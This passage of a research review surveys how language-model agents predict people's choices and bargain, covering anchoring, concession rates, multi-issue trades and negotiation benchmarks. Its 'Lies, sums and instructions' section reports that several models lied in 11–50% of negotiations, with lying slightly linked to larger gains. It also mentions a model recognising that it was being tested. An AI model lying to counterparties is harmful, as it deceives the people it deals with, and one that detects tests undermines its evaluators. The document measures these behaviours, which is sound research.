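*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found this assumption in models of that time by comparing their predictions with people's answers to 9,831 choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between a certain $45 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people would take the certain money. When GPT-4o reasoned first, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the higher average payoff,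 while the real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to the human answers when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

The same tendency appears in a game that economists use as a model of short-term trading. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. But if the others average 30, the target is about 20, and a player who picks 0 can easily lose.

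In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play variants of this game against opponents described to match the human groups in earlier experiments. The models generally played as if their opponents reasoned further ahead than people do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that the models often lose by playing "too smart". But none of them identified that, with only two players, choosing 0 is never worse than choosing any other number.

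Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models advance, their answers about preferences become more like people's, but their answers about beliefs are often rational. A forecast of what others will do is a belief, so the problem may persist in more capable models.

This doesn't fully explain the results with the 80 participants. Gemini 3 Flash predicted far too many trades and GPT-5.6 Sol far too few, so the models didn't make the same mistake about people. For an agent that only needs to predict total demand, such errors matter less if they cancel out across many investors. A shared belief that everyone is rational would be worse because it would bias every forecast in the same direction.

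Feedback from prices can correct a wrong assumption about other traders. Saxena and colleagues placed one agent, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models started by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash also tried to work out what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points a round out of a possible 1,300, compared with 388 for its Qwen opponents. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than its opponents.

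Memorisation may have helped Gemini 3 Flash, since it identified the experiment and sometimes cited the price formula, which wasn't in its prompt. It also played against five copies of one model, which are probably easier to predict than five people.

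## Offers, anchors and concessions between two parties

Every offer in a negotiation between two parties can affect the price, because each side sees the other's last offer before making its own, whereas one agent's order in a large market usually has little effect.

In a simple price negotiation, one side makes an opening offer, the other makes a counteroffer, and both make concessions until one accepts or walks away. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of a used laptop. The seller needs at least $900 and the buyer will pay at most $1,200, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller asks for $1,400 and the buyer offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts.

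The researchers measure a concession against the room a party has left before it reaches its own limit. With *s* as the seller's minimum and *b* as the buyer's maximum,

seller's concession rate = (last offer − new offer) / (last offer − *s*)

buyer's concession rate = (new offer − last offer) / (*b* − last offer)

The laptop seller gave up 250 of the 500 between its first offer and its minimum, or 50%. The buyer gave up 100 of 250, or 40%.

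Two measures describe how an agent does over many negotiations. If *p* is the price,

seller's surplus share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*), and the buyer gets the rest

deal rate = number of agreements / number of negotiations

The laptop deal gave each side half of the $300 surplus. Surplus share covers only negotiations that end in a deal, so it can overstate how well a stubborn agent performs. An agent that takes 80% of the surplus but reaches a deal in only half of its negotiations averages 40%, less than an agent that always reaches a deal and takes 50%. A high deal rate is good only when a bargaining zone exists.

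### What theory predicts when limits are private

Nash's solution puts the bicycle's price at 80, the midpoint of 60 and 100, but it assumes that both sides know both limits. When limits are private, each side gains by exaggerating. In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this case in a game where both sides secretly write down a price and any sale happens at the midpoint of the two prices.

Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A buyer who raises a bid by 1 makes a sale slightly more likely, but pays 0.50 more in every sale that would have happened anyway. Balancing these effects for both sides gives an equilibrium in which, whenever trade is possible,

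buyer's bid = ⅔ *b* + 8⅓ and seller's ask = ⅔ *s* + 25

For the bicycle, the buyer bids 75, the seller asks 65, and they trade at 70. If the buyer's maximum were 80 instead of 100, the bid would be about 62 and the sale would fail, even though it would have created a surplus of 20. In this equilibrium, the parties trade only when the surplus is at least 25, and they realise about 84% of the possible gains.

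Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no trading rules can remove this loss entirely if the parties can't be sure a bargaining zone exists, can refuse to trade and receive no outside subsidy. A missed deal is not always a mistake. Offers also reveal information when bargaining lasts several rounds. A buyer that offers 90 shows that it would pay at least 90, so a buyer that concedes quickly helps the seller decide how long to hold out.

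### How an opening offer moves the price

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models bargain with each other. They found that GPT-4's offers tended to be close to the average of the previous two offers. When an agent splits the difference this way, the opening offer influences all later offers.

Suppose both sides follow this rule exactly when they bargain over the bicycle, and the buyer's first counteroffer is 60 whatever the seller asks.

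| Offer | Seller opens at 120 | Seller opens at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's opening | 120 | 150 |
| Buyer's counteroffer | 60 | 60 |
| Seller | 90 | 105 |
| Buyer | 75 | 82.50 |
| Seller | 82.50 | 93.75 |
| Buyer | 78.75 | 88.13 |
| Price where the offers meet | 80 | 90 |
| Seller's surplus share | 50% | 75% |

The gap between offers halves each time, and they meet at

(opening offer + 2 × first counteroffer) / 3

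Opening 30 higher therefore raises the price by 10, although neither side's limit has changed. An opening of 180 would raise it to 100, the buyer's maximum, and any higher opening would lead to no deal if the buyer keeps to that limit. The buyer can cancel the effect of a higher opening by making a lower counteroffer. Against an opening of 150, countering with 45 instead of 60 brings the price back to 80.

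GPT-4 sometimes split the difference when doing so made no sense. Bianchi and colleagues gave some GPT-4 buyers a maximum price about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers countered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. Telling them to be self-interested didn't significantly change this.

### The evidence for anchoring

In 100 games between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the seller's opening offer and the final price. This alone doesn't show that the opening offer influenced the price, because a seller with high costs tends to open high and settle high.

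Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the test with newer models. They expressed both prices as positions in the bargaining zone, from 0 at the seller's minimum to 1 at the buyer's maximum. The correlation between the two prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers conclude that better reasoning hasn't removed the anchoring bias.

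Their adjustment doesn't solve the problem, however. If every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 45, the opening couldn't explain any difference in price. With a seller's minimum of 20 and a buyer's maximum of 70, the opening and sale positions would be 0.60 and 0.50. With a seller's minimum of 40 and the same maximum, they would be 0.33 and 0.17. The positions would rise and fall together only because the limits changed. This concern is realistic because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with very different costs often opened at the same round numbers, especially 50.

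Experiments that vary the opening offer directly are better evidence. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), copies of GPT-4o agreed on higher prices when the seller used an anchor. In 32 of 50 dialogues, the buyer's satisfaction was still higher than in the version without an anchor.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted better and paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 dialogues. In one dialogue, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,850 with a target of $2,550, and the buyer's target was $1,530. GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

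Who makes the first offer can also affect the price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that a camera sold for less on average when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller opened at either $550 or $520. The same study found that smaller models such as GPT-4o mini sometimes followed an offer with lower ones, moving away from a deal.

### Five models in 15,000 negotiations

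A high opening offer risks driving the other side away. In an experiment on bargaining between entrepreneurs and investors, *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) found that more aggressive openings led to better terms but more failed negotiations.

Bianchi and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they told GPT-4 to be cunning and to insult its opponent while the two divided $100. The cunning player got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the instruction, because more talks ended without a deal.

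Bergemann and colleagues found a model that avoided this trade-off. Each of their five models played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon. The seller always named the first price. The table covers the 400 items for which a bargaining zone existed and averages over all opponents.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Seller's opening, as a multiple of its minimum | Seller's concession rate per round |
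|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 | 54% |

o3 had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum and then conceded faster than any other model. As a buyer, it conceded the most slowly, at 47% a round.

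By these averages, o3 selling the bicycle with a minimum of 60 would open at about 182 and still be asking 85 after two concessions. GPT-4.1 would open at 124 and be asking 75 after two concessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro would open at almost the same price as GPT-4.1 but concede more slowly, so it would be asking 81. The three models' surplus shares follow the same order as their prices after two concessions. A seller can therefore get a high price without an extreme opening, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded more slowly, also had the lowest deal rate of any seller.

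Making large concessions doesn't guarantee a deal. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67% of its remaining room to concede each round, yet it had both the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. It did worst on cheap items, with a 17% share when its maximum price was in the lowest fifth, compared with 30% in the highest fifth, where a wider bargaining zone left more room for mistakes. o3's share stayed between 44% and 50% across all five groups.

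Bergemann and colleagues see o3's selling strategy as a way to charge each buyer a different price. By starting high and coming down, the seller finds out how much a particular buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself.

Two features of the test favoured this strategy. The prompt recommended aggressive openings and gradually smaller concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each model followed advice. Extra rounds also carried no penalty, up to the limit of ten, so a buyer had little reason to leave after an absurd first price. A person with other sellers to call might have left. The results can't prove that o3's openings caused its success, because the test covered only five models and they differ in many ways.

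### Different models, different habits

If bargaining had one best strategy and better models found it, the models' results should become more alike as they improve. Ríos and colleagues tested this with six models available in late 2025. The models negotiated sales in which the seller's minimum was 40 and the buyer's maximum was 60, and each model played 120 games in each role.

Results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, even though its general benchmark scores were close to GPT-4.1's. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. When Gemini had $100 to divide with GPT-4.1 mini, it kept an average of $83.35.

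The researchers describe these patterns as separate strategic equilibria, but they didn't check whether a model could have earned more by playing differently. The results show that the models behave differently, but they don't establish that any of these patterns is an equilibrium.

Language models do not consistently do better as buyers or as sellers. With the same limits of 40 and 60, Bianchi and colleagues found in 2024 that most pairs of models settled below the midpoint of 50, which favors the buyer, and GPT-4 paid only about 41 on average as a buyer. When Ríos and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro bargain with copies of themselves, the seller did better unless the bargaining zone was at least about 50 wide for Claude and 65 for Gemini.

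### When the deal also sets the quantity

In the sales discussed so far, every price in the bargaining zone creates the same surplus, but business contracts often have to settle more than price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu had a supplier and a retailer negotiate both a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier 30, and the retailer sells it for 60. Only the retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. If they agree on the wrong quantity, they lose part of the surplus however they divide the rest.

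The models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each. In the main test, each model bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The benchmark was a Bayesian equilibrium, in which both sides play optimally and update their beliefs from each other's offers.

| | Deal rate | Possible surplus realised | The same, after the cost of delay | Average rounds | Irrational deals |
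|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 95.4% | 66.2% | 2.98 | 6.5% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.4% | 1.25 | |

Each round of delay multiplies the profit by a discount factor δ, so a profit agreed in round *t* is worth δ^(*t* − 1) of its original value. With δ = 0.9, a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value, and with δ = 0.4 it keeps 16%. The agents knew both sides' discount factors but still took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark.

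Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure of 66.2% as a stress test. It doesn't mean that a firm using these agents would lose a third of its profits, since a round between two programs takes seconds and the real loss from delay may be tiny. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds in the comparable cases, but the surplus realised before discounting hardly changed.

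The irrational deals are more worrying, because the prompt told agents to reject any contract that would lose them money. Negotiations ended in such a deal 36.2% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 20.0% of the time with Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons before answering. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that does.

Most of these errors came from retailers that paid more than they could expect to earn. Suppose a retailer earns 60 per unit sold, and demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10. If the retailer orders 80 units, it will sometimes have stock left over, so it can expect to sell about 76 and earn about 4,561. If it just multiplies 80 by 60, it will expect to earn 4,800. It would then think that paying 4,700 leaves a profit of 100, when the expected result is a loss of 139.

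### Do stronger models bargain better?

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. They had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves over a house, and compared the results with those of earlier negotiations between people. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000.

People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. The reasoning model o4-mini settled at about $226,300, and GPT-4.1 nano at $228,500. Sellers often opened close to their minimum or revealed it early.

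The researchers also fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round *x* = *d* + *m* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *d* is the centre of the offers, *m* is half of the total movement, *a* is the speed of concession and *c* is its timing. The curve can describe a negotiator who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. By this measure, people concentrated their concessions in a short part of the negotiation, while buyers using GPT-4.1 mini conceded steadily throughout. But the negotiations lasted only about five turns, and a curve with four adjustable values can fit almost any series that short.

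The models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. When given full details of the house, GPT-4.1 nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was in a strong position or desperate to sell. o4-mini settled at a higher price with the desperate seller ($235,000) than with the strong one ($226,300). In these tests, the prompt gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum, so buyers that insisted on this price may have just been following instructions.

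We can't tell from this evidence whether stronger models bargain better. All four models are small, and the study didn't test their capability separately. Each model also bargained against a copy of itself, so a price that was bad for one copy was good for the other, and every price between the two limits created the same $10,000 surplus.

| | Shah and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues | Liang and Xu |
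|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four small OpenAI models | Five frontier models of 2025 | Nine models in three tiers |
| Task | Price of one house | Prices of 600 items | Quantity and payment |
| Opponents | Copies | All five models | Copies, then some other models |
| Main measures | Price and timing of concessions | Surplus share and deal rate | Surplus created, its division, delay and losses |

Liang and Xu measured how much surplus models created, which the house sale couldn't show. The stronger models created more because they chose better quantities, closed more deals and checked profits more reliably, all of which partly test calculation. They weren't faster, though, and the three tiers of models did about equally well once delay was penalized.

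A stronger model takes a larger share of the surplus against some opponents but not others. GPT-5.2 got 64.8% when it sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini and 52.3% when it was the buyer. But relative strength predicted the split poorly when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max got 61.2% when it bought from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and only 21.0% when it was the seller.

The experiment could explain only 7% of the variation in surplus created and 15% of the variation in how the parties divided it. The rest came from other factors, including chance. In the study's summary, capability explains 66% of the variation in surplus and patience, set by the discount factors, explains 90% of the variation in its division, but these figures are shares of the explained variation only.

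Even the flagship models divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. In negotiations between flagships from different companies, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller should have received 91.4% of the surplus but got 80.6%. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller should have received 13.1% but got 46.1%. This resembles GPT-4's tendency to split the difference, though a bias toward fair prices might also explain it.

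None of these studies tested the leading models of November 2026. The closest evidence on a leading model comes from the vending-machine test, in which Claude Fable 5.2 bargained weakly with its suppliers, though it had recognised that it was in a test.

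## Reading the other side and using what is learned

An agent that always opens high and concedes slowly can do well without knowing anything about its opponent. To do better, it has to infer what the other side values, predict how they will respond to each possible offer, and use that knowledge to choose the most profitable offer. Models did poorly at predicting what investors will trade, which requires only the first two steps. A negotiator that gets both of those right can still fail at the third, for example by using what it knows about a buyer to please the buyer rather than to profit.

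### Trading one issue for another

When a negotiation is only about price, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. With more issues, both sides can gain if each gives up what it values less. In an example from EPFL (2024), two friends share a pizza. One dislikes cheese and cares more about avoiding it than about the number of slices, so this friend can give up slices in return for a less cheesy pizza.

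Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on the price of a van but not on the delivery date or the warranty. Fast delivery is worth $400 to the buyer and costs the seller $100. A full warranty is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $300. The table counts any cost the seller avoids as a gain for the seller.

| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split halfway | $250 | $200 | $450 |
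| Fast delivery, half the warranty | $450 | $150 | $600 |
| Fast delivery, no warranty | $400 | $300 | $700 |
| Fast delivery, no warranty, buyer pays $100 more | $300 | $400 | $700 |

Splitting both issues wastes $250, although it looks fair. Fast delivery without a warranty is efficient, meaning no other deal would help one side without hurting the other.

To earn $400, the seller has to infer that the buyer cares most about speed, predict that the buyer would rather pay $100 extra than go back to the even split, and ask for the money. A seller that learns what the buyer wants and simply provides it earns $150. The two sides' combined total is higher than with the even split, but the seller would have earned more by ignoring the buyer's priorities.

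### Knowing priorities without profiting from them

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found agents that behaved much like this accommodating seller. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and trade-in value. Each agent knew its own preferences, which a program drew at random, and the researchers varied which side also got a ranked list of the other's.

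Each condition had 100 negotiations. Scores range from 0, where an agent is indifferent between the deal and walking away, to 1, its ideal contract. They cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
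| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, which could be due to chance. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. It's fairly clear that the information didn't help the seller, but less clear that it did any harm.

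The agents that were told the other side's preferences had noticed this information. Another language model read the agents' private reasoning and listed each belief about the other side, such as "wants a lower price". A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, but because the answers were in their prompts, this shows that they paid attention, not that they could infer preferences. The uninformed agents' accuracy is better evidence of inference, and it was lower but still above chance.

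To measure whether agents used these beliefs, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer:

concession = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ), over the terms the agent believes the other side cares about

own gain = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θ*) × Δ, over the agent's own *K* most important terms

Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's last offer, *d* is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers, and *θ* is the weight the agent itself gives the term. A good trade should combine a concession with a gain, but in most conditions the agent's own gain on turns when it made a concession averaged near zero or below.

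This measure can miss profitable trades because it uses only the sign of each weight. If the van seller moves from the even split to fast delivery and no warranty, it loses half a step on one term and gains half a step on the other. Its measured gain is then 0, even though it is $100 better off. The measure also misses any concession that the other side reciprocates a few turns later.

The final contracts are stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for a term such as the car's model or interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior should have received a higher price in return, but on average their prices were within $1,000 of those other sellers received. The price depended mostly on the first price mentioned, which is another case of anchoring.

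The researchers then tried to force better trades by requiring each agent, before every offer, to name something to give up and something to demand in return. This didn't make contracts between fully informed agents more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller answered by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000, which cancelled the buyer's trade even though both offers were sensible.

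Information about priorities did make the contracts more efficient. In the second experiment, the average distance from the nearest efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides had this information. The agents seem to have used it for their joint benefit. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling them that reaching a deal was important, though it also told them not to give things away for nothing.

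### Thirteen agents against a programmed opponent

When both negotiators are language models, it's hard to tell whether one did badly or the other did well. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces one side with a program that has three hidden traits: its price limit, its urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The program chooses its own moves, and GPT-5.2 puts them into words. According to the benchmark's website, the program penalises fast concessions and rewards firmness.

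Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price, with up to ten rounds in each. In 600 of these there was no bargaining zone, meaning no price that both sides could accept. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran three simple programs that move a fixed percentage of the distance to their own limit with every offer. The table shows nine of the models and the three programs. The first three columns cover the 1,200 negotiations in which a deal was possible.

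| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Surplus share, counting failures as 0 | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
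| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 0.242 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | |
| Program conceding 10% | 94.5% | 30.7% | 29.0% | |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% | |

The deal rate is a poor measure of how well the newer models bargain, since all of them closed at least 95% of the possible deals. Doubao closed the most but took only about half of the surplus. When it made the first offer as a seller, it settled after about two rounds on average, while GLM-5.1 took five. The models also almost always walked away when there was no bargaining zone, with the 13 of them together making just one deal in those negotiations.

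All the newer models beat the simple programs, while GPT-4o mini lost to all three. In one negotiation, GPT-4o mini needed at least 30.9 and the buyer would have paid up to 51.6. It asked for 90, refused to lower its price, and quit after one counteroffer. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 needed at least 49.6 and the buyer would have paid up to 82.6. Claude asked for 88, then 83, then 79, which the buyer accepted, giving Claude 89% of the surplus.

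These differences add up when an agent depends on its earlier profits. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models $100 each and had them buy from suppliers for 50 periods, charging them for every round of bargaining. Five models finished with an average of $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of its four runs and GPT-4o mini in two.

**Cues.** Some versions of the program hinted at its stance through the tone of its messages. All 13 models earned less when they got these hints. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of surplus and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led agents to concede too much. In a separate test without any written messages, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each took about 4 points more of the surplus in their deals, so the wording itself seems to have reduced their earnings. The loss from hints was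 smaller for all 11 models tested on negotiations based on real Amazon prices.

The agents also reported their estimates of the program's hidden traits. More accurate estimates were not associated with better results. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but ranked ninth of 13 for surplus. GPT-4o mini's estimates were more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it earned less than a third as much.

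The frontier models' estimates also did not improve over the ten rounds. This may be partly because easy negotiations end early, leaving harder opponents for later rounds. Stated beliefs may also understate what a model has worked out. In their study of strategic games, Sobotka and colleagues recovered opponents' strategies more accurately from open models' internal activity than from the models' answers.

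### What better information would be worth

If agents can't use what they know, telling them more shouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the share of the surplus each model took in negotiations without written messages, counting failed negotiations as 0.

| What the agent knew about the program | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Only its offers and decisions | 55.8% | 20.1% |
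| Also its rules, urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
| Also its price limit | 96.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 clearly can profit from knowing its opponent's limit, though this is easy, since it only has to offer a price just inside that limit. GPT-4o mini stated the limit almost perfectly but still earned no more than before. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model failing to use what it knows, but GPT-4o mini is a small, old model.

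For stronger models, part of the gap between their usual results and the best possible ones comes from missing information, since even a perfect negotiator can't charge a buyer's maximum without knowing it. In another test, the researchers gave agents the exact probabilities that an ideal statistician would assign to the hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, so drawing better conclusions from the same offers would not have helped them much.

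Part of the gap comes from poor strategy. Zhang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote GPT-5's instructions and kept the versions that worked best. The final version raised GPT-5's average score from 0.674 to 0.776 without telling it anything more about the opponent. (The score also counts each correct decision to walk away as 1.) GPT-5 made fewer but better deals, and closed 38% of the gap to a reference program with full information.

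### How much an opponent could gain

The program in TERMS-Bench follows fixed rules, so it doesn't look for an agent's weaknesses as a real opponent might. In the bicycle sale, suppose the buyer first counters with 60 and both sides then keep splitting the difference. If the seller opens at 180, the offers run 180, 60, 120, 90, 105 and so on, and converge on 100, which is the most the buyer will pay and 20 more than the even split. The buyer's exploitability, the amount an opponent can gain from its predictable errors, is therefore at least 20.

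A 2026 workshop paper, *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, tests whether agents can be exploited in auctions, markets and public goods games, where researchers can calculate the equilibrium. It compares the agents' results with that equilibrium and pits them against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. Even in simple games, they often reached inefficient outcomes.

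Distance from equilibrium alone is a poor measure of exploitability. In a typical public goods game, players put money into a pot, which grows and then pays out equally to everyone. Each player gets back less than a dollar from each dollar they put in, so in equilibrium nobody contributes. A group of agents that all contribute is far from equilibrium but earns more than it would in equilibrium. A selfish player who joins can exploit the group by taking a share without contributing. Tests against adversarial opponents are therefore better evidence of exploitability.

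In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues have agents divide a set of items that each side values differently. They treat the choice of agent as a move in a larger game and look for that game's equilibria. An agent that does well against today's opponents may do badly once people start choosing agents to beat it.

### Against trained business students

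The best evidence that language models can negotiate well comes from games against people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds.

In the first case, GPT-5 and the students negotiated the price of a property. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in 68 successful negotiations and the students took 39.7%, a statistically significant difference. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students bargained with each other over the same property, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5's advantage came from being the buyer.

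The second case was a job offer with seven issues, and the researchers balanced the roles. The students had just received coaching in this type of negotiation, while GPT-5 had a scaffold that tracked both sides' intentions and planned its tactics. In 40 successful negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the surplus. This lead could be due to chance, but 40 negotiations are too few to show that the two sides were equally good.

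Both results are evidence against the view that language models are simply bad negotiators. Shah and colleagues found large differences between models and people, but the models in their study bargained with copies of themselves. GPT-5 negotiated directly with trained people and did at least as well as they did.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the joint surplus that pairs created in another job-offer negotiation with several issues. The 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale. Two copies of GPT-5 bargaining with each other scored significantly higher than the students, at 0.960. Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and GPT-4.1 (0.805) scored significantly lower. With the scaffold, their scores rose to 0.903 and 0.895, and no model was significantly worse than the students.

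These 13 models are not typical, because the researchers chose them from 326 partly by checking that they could complete this same job negotiation. Still, the scaffold worked better than Cosentino and colleagues' requirement to name a trade before each offer. This may be because the scaffold kept track of the other side's aims throughout the conversation, but the models and tasks also differed.

### Lies, sums and instructions

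Models with similar results lied at very different rates. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts of negotiations between models for lies. Without the scaffold, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% for Grok 4.

Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in negotiations over several issues to 50.4% in those over price alone, and o4-mini's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. When only price is at stake, negotiators do much of their persuading with claims the other side can't check, such as a rival offer or an urgent need for cash.

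Models that lied more than their opponents also took slightly more of the surplus. The study estimates an increase of 3.23 percentage points for each one-unit difference in lie rates. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap in lie rates between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to less than 1 percentage point of surplus. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that lying caused the larger share.

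Calculation accuracy varied even more. GPT-5.2 scored 100% and GPT-5 99.6%, while Grok 3 scored 15.3% and GPT-4.1 5.4%. Yet pairs of Grok 3 agents created about as much surplus as pairs of students. The scaffold reduced some models' accuracy. In negotiations with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the scaffold added more text to keep track of.

Some models also failed to follow instructions at the end of a negotiation. Claude Opus 4.5 recorded its final decision in the required format only 68.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.9%. They often added an explanation to an otherwise correct answer. In a real system, that could stop a good deal from going through. Most models almost never accepted a deal worse than their alternative, but ERNIE-4.5 did so about 5% of the time.

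### How a weak strategy can earn a good result

A model can earn a lot of money without reading its opponent if its usual bargaining style is a good one. In TERMS-Bench, the models' styles changed little across the six versions of the opponent program. Claude Opus 4.6 generally opened high and conceded slowly against all of them. Its high score shows that this style works well against opponents that reward firmness, but does not show that Claude adapted to each one.

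A pair of agents can also create a large surplus without either one bargaining hard. If the van seller gives the buyer fast delivery at no extra charge, the total surplus rises from $450 to $600 while the seller's gain falls. GPT-5's high totals with copies of itself are therefore consistent with the finding that informed sellers gained nothing from their information. The two results also come from different models.

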